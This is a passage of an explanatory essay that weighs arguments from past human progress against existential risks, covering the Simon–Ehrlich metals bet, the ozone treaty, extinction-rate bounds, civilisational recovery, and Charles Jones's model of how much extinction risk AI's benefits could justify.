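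Estimates for all ages are even less certain. In *Update on Lives Lost from USAID Cuts*, Kenny and Sandefur (2025) estimate that the fall in American aid spending may have caused 500,000 to 1,000,000 deaths. Using new commitments of money instead of spending, their range is 670,000 to 1.6 million. In *We Don’t Know the Impact of Humanitarian Aid Cuts*, Kenny warns that nobody has representative data from humanitarian emergencies, where the effects may be worst. Mark Suzman, the head of the Gates Foundation, blames the aid cuts for most of the rise in child deaths but doesn't know whether 2025 was an anomaly or the start of a long reversal (Edgecliffe-Johnson, 2026, *Gates Foundation CEO says philanthropists are ‘losing the argument’*).

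### The argument from past progress

The economist Julian Simon, Steven Pinker, the physician Hans Rosling and the data scientist Hannah Ritchie have all used records like these to argue for optimism. Their books differ a good deal, but they share an argument that goes roughly like this:

1. Living conditions have improved enormously over the past two centuries.
2. They improved mostly because people solved problems.
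3. People are becoming better at solving problems, because more of them have an education, and each generation starts with what earlier ones discovered.
4. Conditions will therefore probably continue to improve.

There is good evidence that people solved problems, at least in health. In the Elsevier article *What if halving premature deaths was a new reality?*, Gavin Yamey, a professor of global health, cites research that attributes 80% of the fall in child mortality in poorer countries between 1970 and 2000 to new health technologies. Governments also matter. Parrou and Kraus describe how Rwanda trained 58,000 community health workers, four in every village, to treat children near their homes. Rwanda's child mortality has fallen by about 80% since 2000.

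It is less clear that problem-solving is getting better overall. Yamey expects about 450 new medicines, vaccines and tests for infections and conditions of pregnancy and birth by 2050. But the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that maintaining the pace of improvement in computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If each new problem is harder, progress can slow even as the number of researchers grows. People also have to use the solutions they already have. Children still die of diarrhoea, even though the rehydration salts and zinc to treat a child cost a few cents.

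The four writers disagree most about whether progress is automatic. Simon comes closest to saying that it is. In *The Ultimate Resource* (1981), he argues that a shortage raises prices, which gives people a reason to find new supplies, use less or invent a substitute. They usually end up better off than if the shortage had never occurred. Even so, he thinks this process requires free markets, though it doesn't require anyone to set out to improve the world.

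Pinker gives more credit to science, reason and humane institutions, which people can abandon. He also counts the decline of war as progress, though that trend is much more doubtful than the fall in child mortality. Rosling called himself a "possibilist" instead of an optimist. In *Factfulness* (2018), written with Ola Rosling and Anna Rosling Rönnlund, he warned readers not to assume that a straight line on a chart will stay straight. He also listed five global risks that worried him: a pandemic, a financial collapse, a world war, climate change and extreme poverty. Ritchie, in *Not the End of the World* (2024), thinks people could solve the main environmental problems within a few decades, but only if they work at it.

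If progress depends on effort, child deaths should rise when governments stop paying for vaccines and clinics, so the recent setbacks and aid cuts are consistent with what Pinker, Rosling and Ritchie believe. But then they can expect improvement only if people keep making the effort, which the past record doesn't guarantee.

### A bet on metal prices

In 1980 Simon bet money on his view against the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who expected a growing population to run short of resources. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose five metals (copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten) and notionally bought $200 worth of each. If the basket cost more in 1990, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay them the difference, and if it cost less, they would pay him.

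The world's population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, but the real price of all five metals fell. The basket lost about 58% of its value, and in October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

Simon was also lucky. Metal prices were high in 1980 after the inflation of the 1970s, a recession then reduced demand, and the cartel holding up the price of tin collapsed in 1985. Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski found in *Luck or Skill?* (2010) that Ehrlich would have won the same bet in most of the ten-year periods since 1900.

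So the bet is poor evidence for either side. Ten years of prices can't show whether resources are becoming scarce, because booms, recessions and cartels move prices far more than the long-term trend does. The bet does count against Ehrlich's more dramatic predictions, since the world did not run short of these metals even in the decades when he would have won.

The two men never agreed on another bet. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered to bet Simon on 15 trends, including the global temperature and the area of cropland per person. Simon refused because he wanted to bet on measures of human welfare, such as life expectancy. Both sides could have been right about their chosen measures, since people can live longer even while the condition of the planet worsens.

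### A famine that did not come and a disaster that people prevented

Ehrlich predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever emergency programmes the world began. Famines killed a few million people in that decade, while the world's population grew by about 750 million.

The forecast failed partly because it treated food production as nearly fixed. Plant breeders had already developed wheat and rice that yielded far more grain, and India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. Much of the work to prevent famine had begun before Ehrlich's book appeared, and he had said no such effort could succeed in time.

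Governments acted on warnings about the ozone layer, which blocks most of the sun's ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy ozone. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to limit the gases. They later tightened the agreement and have now phased out almost all of the gases. According to a 2022 UN assessment, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica.

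In a simulation by Paul Newman and colleagues (2009) of a world without the treaty, CFC use kept growing by 3% a year and destroyed about two-thirds of the world's ozone by 2065. The original warning was therefore correct about what would happen if nobody acted.

It would be a mistake to list Ehrlich's forecast and the ozone warning together as disasters that never came. Ehrlich's error is a reason to distrust forecasts that ignore how people adapt. The ozone warning succeeded because governments acted on it, so citing it as evidence that warnings are usually exaggerated would discourage similar responses. Such lists also leave out warnings that came true, such as those before 2020 that the world was unprepared for a pandemic.

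Some dangers are harder to deal with than the damage CFCs did to the ozone layer. A small number of companies made CFCs, and they could develop substitutes at a bearable cost. Fossil fuels are much harder to replace, which is one reason emissions are still so high decades after climate scientists warned about them.

### Rare disasters and dangerous inventions

The main objection to the argument from progress is that a long run of improvement is weak evidence about rare events that could end it. People who raise this objection accept that conditions have improved and would probably keep improving in an ordinary century. The philosopher Bertrand Russell gave the example of a chicken whose owner feeds it every day and eventually wrings its neck. Each feeding gave the chicken more evidence that the man would feed it again, so it had the most evidence on the morning he killed it.

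The record of human development is weak evidence about the risk of catastrophe. Suppose one forecaster thinks the chance of a global catastrophe has been 0.1% a year since 1945, and another thinks it has been 1%. The chance of eighty years without a catastrophe is 92% at the lower rate and 45% at the higher. The record therefore favours the lower rate by only about two to one, although the two rates imply very different risks over the next 75 years, 7% and 53%. Longer lives and better schools add little to the comparison, because both forecasters would expect them in years without a catastrophe. A person can expect human development to continue and consistently accept the superforecasters' 9% chance of a catastrophe by 2100.

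The inventions behind much of the progress may also be making such events more likely. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys any civilisation that discovers it. People have not discovered one so far, but they can't un-invent a technology, and they have no reliable way to tell in advance whether it will be a black ball.

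Bostrom's main example is nuclear weapons. The physics happens to require uranium or plutonium that only a government can easily produce. He asks what would have happened if people could have made the weapons at home from sand, glass and a microwave oven. If only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, there would still be thousands of them, and no ordinary police force could stop them all. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He doesn't claim to know that the urn contains a black ball.

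The ozone story partly supports him. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that bromine destroys ozone far more effectively than chlorine. If industry had happened to develop similar gases based on bromine, the world might have had an ozone hole everywhere, in every season, in the 1970s, before scientists knew enough to explain it.

Optimists reply that the long trend has continued through severe shocks, including two world wars, the influenza of 1918 and COVID-19. Technology also helps people defend themselves. Vaccine makers had an authorised COVID-19 vaccine within a year of learning the virus's genetic sequence, and Oliver Watson and colleagues (2022) estimate that the first year of vaccination prevented 14.4 million deaths from the disease. Pinker argues in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that powerful technologies usually require many people working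 together, so a lone fanatic would struggle to use one. He thinks frightening scenarios are too easy to invent, and that fear of them may lead people to give up on solving real problems. Halting progress would also be dangerous, since a poorer world with less science would be less able to deal with a new disease or an approaching asteroid.

This reply is convincing for dangers that leave time to respond, such as most diseases. It is weaker for a technology that could do irreparable damage the first time something goes wrong, because people have usually solved problems by learning from failures they survived. Pinker's point about lone fanatics would also be much weaker if AI could supply the expertise they lack, as Grey and Segerie fear.

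For the worst cases, Bostrom considers close surveillance of everyone, backed by some form of effective world government. Optimists have a better argument against this remedy, which is that a government with those powers might become a permanent tyranny. Bostrom accepts that this could happen and that it would itself be an existential catastrophe.

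## Survival, recovery and the benefits expected from AI

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, and a record that long limits how large some dangers can be. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses this record to estimate the highest plausible risk of extinction from natural causes, including any that nobody has thought of.

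If the risk were a constant 1 in 14,000 a year, humanity's chance of surviving 200,000 years would be (1 − 1/14,000)<sup>200,000</sup>, or less than one in a million. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues are therefore almost certain that the true risk is lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would be 10%, so a risk above that level is unlikely but possible. The figure of 1 in 870,000 that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites comes from the same calculation, using the two million years since the genus *Homo* appeared.

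Over 75 years, the two higher rates amount to cumulative risks of about 0.5% and 0.09%. The first isn't very comforting, since it is half the superforecasters' figure for extinction from all causes, but it is a deliberately cautious upper limit, not an estimate.

### The anthropic shadow

No species can find a record of its own extinction. If a thousand planets had intelligent species and disasters wiped out 90% of those species before they developed science, the scientists on the other hundred planets would all find that their ancestors had survived, and might wrongly conclude that their planets were safe. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* criticises an earlier safety argument for ignoring this effect, and *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) uses a toy model to show how it leads survivors to underestimate the danger. Researchers call this bias the "anthropic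 shadow".

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues answer that survivors on dangerous planets would usually have short histories. If species typically died out within 1,000 years, the few that developed science would have to do so early, so their scientists would look back on about 1,000 years of survival instead of humanity's 200,000. In the simplest model, where science can develop by chance in any year, the anthropic shadow raises the upper limits by less than a factor of two.

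This answer works only if science can appear early in a species' history. If science always took exactly 200,000 years to develop, every species with scientists would have survived at least that long, however dangerous its planet. But the timing doesn't seem to be fixed. People in parts of Africa made art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

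Other species provide a further check, because scientists could exist whether or not those species had died out. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and mammals in general go extinct at rates well below 1 in 87,000 a year. There is also no good evidence that humans ever came very close to extinction. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* mentions a speculative hypothesis that a huge eruption in Sumatra 74,000 years ago left only about 1,000 people alive, but archaeologists have since found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption.

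The method works only for dangers that have stayed the same or shrunk over human history, so it can't put an upper limit on the risk from AI or nuclear weapons. Even if nuclear weapons had carried an extinction risk of almost 3% a year for the past eighty years, humanity would still have had a 10% chance of surviving until now.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think human-made extinction risks are probably larger than natural ones. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the risk of extinction in 1962 would have been at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the most cautious upper limit on the risk from natural causes.

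### Rebuilding after a collapse

A catastrophe that kills most people would do less lasting harm if the survivors could rebuild. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that they probably could. He advised the researcher Luisa Rodriguez, who may have spent more time on this question than anyone else, according to 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*.

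In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, Rodriguez judges it very unlikely that the survivors would die out after a nuclear winter that killed 90% of people, and fairly unlikely even if 99.99% died, which would leave 800,000. She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not only when the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

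One of Rodriguez's main reasons is that survivors would live in many separate places. Suppose eight million people survived in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group had a 99% chance of dying out. If the groups' fates were independent, the chance of losing all of them would be 0.99<sup>800</sup>, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000 and the same odds, the chance would be 45%, though she doubts that such large groups would fare so badly. Their fates wouldn't be fully independent if they faced the same cold or disease, so the calculation is most reassuring for disasters that spare some regions.

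Survivors would need skills that most people in rich countries have lost. The men of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic while the local Inuit, who knew how to hunt there, lived well. But Rodriguez estimates that one to two billion people are subsistence farmers, and many of them could carry on without modern industry. Leftover food would give others time to learn these skills.

The Black Death is a common example of recovery. It killed between a quarter and half of all Europeans, according to A Happier World's video based on MacAskill's chapter. What We Owe The Future's *End Notes* report that European wages more than doubled over the following century, perhaps because there was more land for each worker. Hiroshima also recovered, and by 1955 it had more people than before the atomic bomb.

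Neither case is much like a global collapse. The plague left fields, tools and buildings intact, and Hiroshima had help from the rest of Japan. Birth rates were also much higher in medieval Europe than in rich countries today. *Population After a Catastrophe*, an online analysis using three models of population growth, finds that the population is unlikely to recover fully. A commenter on the analysis points out that the Black Death doesn't refute this, because it struck before the shift to smaller families that accompanies development.

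Rome is a less encouraging precedent. The city had about a million people at its height and didn't reach that number again until the twentieth century. In a draft on rebuilding industry, Rodriguez notes that builders also lost the ability to make concrete structures and didn't regain it until 1824, even though they could still visit the Pantheon. She thinks books would help survivors avoid such losses. About 80,000 of the world's roughly 2.6 million libraries are in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. Books are much less useful for skills that people learn by practice, such as surgery.

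A post on *irrecoverable collapse* argues that survivors could not industrialise in the same way again because people have already burned the fossil fuels that were easiest to reach. Rodriguez replies that plenty of accessible coal remains. In 2018 a single American surface mine produced about 100 million tons, twice the output of all Britain in 1850. Survivors could also make charcoal from wood. This is a good answer for one collapse, but she is less sure there would be enough fuel to recover from many.

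Rodriguez puts the chance of regaining modern technology at 97–99.99%. She estimates that rebuilding would take between 100 and 33,000 years, then calculates humanity's chance of avoiding natural extinction for that long, given a risk of 1 in 870,000 a year. This assumes that survivors would eventually rebuild if nothing killed them first, and critics mostly dispute this assumption. Farming began independently in several parts of the world, but the industrial revolution happened only once, so nobody can tell how likely it was. Rodriguez warns that parts of her draft are likely to be substantially wrong. She has also become less optimistic since writing it, mainly because extreme warming could make farming harder for hundreds of thousands of years.

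A rebuilt civilisation would also face the dangers of nuclear weapons and AI again. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* points out that researchers have studied this stage much less than recovery itself. If survivors had a 90% chance of rebuilding and then an 80% chance of getting through the dangers that followed, their chance of doing both would be 72%.

Recovery matters most for the threats that are likely to leave survivors. MacAskill ranks nuclear war and climate change below AI and engineered diseases as threats to humanity's long-term future, according to The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism*. The prospect of recovery is much less reassuring for AI, because a hostile system could prevent people from rebuilding, as Ord feared.

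### What Amodei expects from AI

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei of Anthropic describes what AI could do for people if they avoid its dangers. He imagines systems more capable than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, running as millions of copies. He thinks biology and medicine could make 50 to 100 years of progress within five to ten years of these systems' arrival. This might prevent or cure nearly all natural infectious diseases, eliminate most cancer and double the human lifespan to about 150 years. For poor countries, his "dream scenario" is economic growth of 20% a year, which would make an economy about six times as large in a decade.

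Amodei runs a company that sells AI, so he has a reason to emphasise its benefits, although he also warns of its dangers. He argues that a few discoveries, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, account for much of the progress in biology, and that AI could make such discoveries ten times as frequent. He accepts that experiments on cells, animals and people would still take time.

So far, AI has sped up drug design much more than drug testing. In June 2025, *Nature Medicine* published a trial of rentosertib, a drug for a fatal lung-scarring disease. Insilico Medicine had used AI to choose the protein the drug acts on and to design the molecule. Over 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost 20. But the trial included only 71 patients across four groups, so larger trials would be needed to confirm the result.

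A 2024 review by Jayatunga and colleagues found that 80–90% of AI-discovered drugs had passed the first phase of human trials, which mainly tests safety. About 40% passed the second, which begins to test whether a drug works. That is close to the usual rate for all drugs, though the sample was small.

The claim that lifespan could double again is the hardest to support. Amodei points out that life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, so another doubling would continue the trend. But much of that rise came from saving children, and preventing all remaining deaths before age five would add only about three years to world life expectancy. Most of the rest of the gain would have to come from slowing ageing, and nobody has yet shown that a drug can do this in people.

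There is also no sign yet of the wider effects on economic growth or human development. This doesn't refute Amodei, because his five to ten years begin only when much more capable systems exist. Even then, new medicines would have to reach the people who need them.

AI might also lower other existential risks, for instance by speeding up vaccine development or, if it became superintelligent, by preventing wars. Ord's figures give a rough upper limit for this benefit. His total risk of 1 in 6 includes 1 in 10 for AI, which leaves about 7 percentage points for everything else. Even an AI that removed all the other risks would therefore lower the total by less than the 10 points that AI adds.

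Superforecasters attribute more of the risk of human extinction by 2100 to other causes than to AI. They put the total risk at 1%, with AI accounting for 0.38 percentage points and other causes for roughly 0.6. AI could remove only some of the non-AI risks, and it might increase others, such as engineered pandemics. The benefit of reducing these risks would be larger if it lasted for many centuries.

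### Jones's model of growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones tries to calculate how much risk of extinction the benefits of AI would justify. He starts with a case in which people must decide when to stop using an AI that, each year they use it, raises everyone's consumption by 10% but has a 1% chance of killing everyone.

Whether people should use the AI depends on how much they value being alive compared with being richer. Americans' willingness to pay for safety implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times the average person's yearly consumption of $40,000. A 1% risk of death is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption. That is less than the 10% gain from the AI, so using it is worthwhile at first. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to their consumption. They should stop using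 the AI when a year of life is worth ten times their consumption, because the 1% risk then offsets the whole gain.

How soon they reach that point depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Let *c* be consumption as a multiple of today's level, and let being dead count as zero. Jones compares two common assumptions about how good a year of life is:

*u* = 6 + ln *c*, or *u* = 7 − 1/*c*.

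Two measures of how good life is both give a value of 6 today, but they lead to different conclusions about how long people should use an AI that makes them richer and risks extinction. Under the first, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount, without limit, so people should use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a 33% chance of extinction. Under the second, life can never be better than 7, however rich people become, so they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk of extinction.

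The 10% and 1% figures are only illustrations, and Jones calls his risk figures "completely made up". If the AI had a 2% chance each year of killing everyone, the risk would cost 12% of consumption, and people shouldn't use the AI at all under either assumption.

### Why longer lives change the answer

In Jones's second model, people take a single gamble when they adopt AI. The model gives the largest risk of extinction worth accepting, so it doesn't require a guess at the yearly risk. Jones assumes that without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives an average lifespan of 100 years. The model discounts future benefits by 1% a year for the passage of time (after allowing for births) and by another 1% a year for deaths.

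Under the second assumption, the total value of the future without AI is 7/0.02 − 1/0.04, or 325. If AI raises growth to 10%, the total is 7/0.02 − 1/0.12, or about 342. That is only slightly higher, so the largest acceptable risk is 1 − 325/342, or about 5%. But if AI also halves the death rate, the total rises to 7/0.015 − 1/0.115, or 458, and the largest acceptable risk becomes 29%.

The table gives Jones's results, including an extreme case in which AI makes consumption unlimited. His parameter *γ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. It is 1 under the first assumption and 2 under the second.

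| Value of extra consumption | 10% growth | 10% growth, lifespan of 200 years | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption, lifespan of 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls slowly (*γ* = 1.01) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| Falls quickly (*γ* = 2) | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| Falls faster still (*γ* = 3) | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Longer lives matter so much because they add years of life, which extinction would take away. A rich person gains little from more consumption but a great deal from another hundred years. Jones's doubling of the lifespan is close to what Amodei predicts. With *γ* at 2, Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% risk is too high to justify AI for growth alone, but low enough if people also live for 200 years. The case for accepting the risk would then depend on longer lives, the benefit with the weakest evidence.

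People could also reasonably disagree about whether to take the gamble. Those in poor countries have more to gain from higher consumption, so they might accept a risk that richer people would refuse, but everyone would face the same chance of extinction.

### Future generations and the option to wait

Contrary to one objection, Jones's model includes the later generations who would never exist after an extinction, though it gives less weight to benefits that come later. In the case of unlimited consumption, with *γ* at 2, reducing that discount lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't lengthen lives, and the acceptable risk approaches zero as the discount does. If AI doubles the lifespan, however, the same reduction raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because all the later generations would live longer too.

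The 91% depends partly on population growth, because Jones keeps the birth rate fixed while fewer people die. He also gives a simpler example in which the same number of people are born every year, so doubling their lifespan doubles the number alive at any time. Someone who only wants to maximise the total years of good life would then accept up to a 50% chance of extinction. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse than the loss of those years would accept a much lower chance.

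Jones acknowledges a related limitation of the model, which treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people because each person's risk is the same in both cases. But when only some people die, survivors can raise children and keep institutions going. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) uses a separate economic model to show that having children can partly make up for the risk of individual death but not for the risk of extinction. People who care about their descendants should therefore fear extinction more than their own chance of dying would suggest.

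The model also compares using AI only with never using it, but as Jones notes, people could wait until it is safer. Suppose a ten-year delay would lower the risk of extinction from 10% to 5%. With eight billion people alive, that would prevent 400 million deaths on average. About 60 million people die each year, so if AI would have halved the death rate, the delay would lead to about 300 million more deaths. With these invented numbers, waiting is better even for someone who ignores future generations. But if the delay lowered the risk by only one percentage point, it would cause far more deaths than it prevented.
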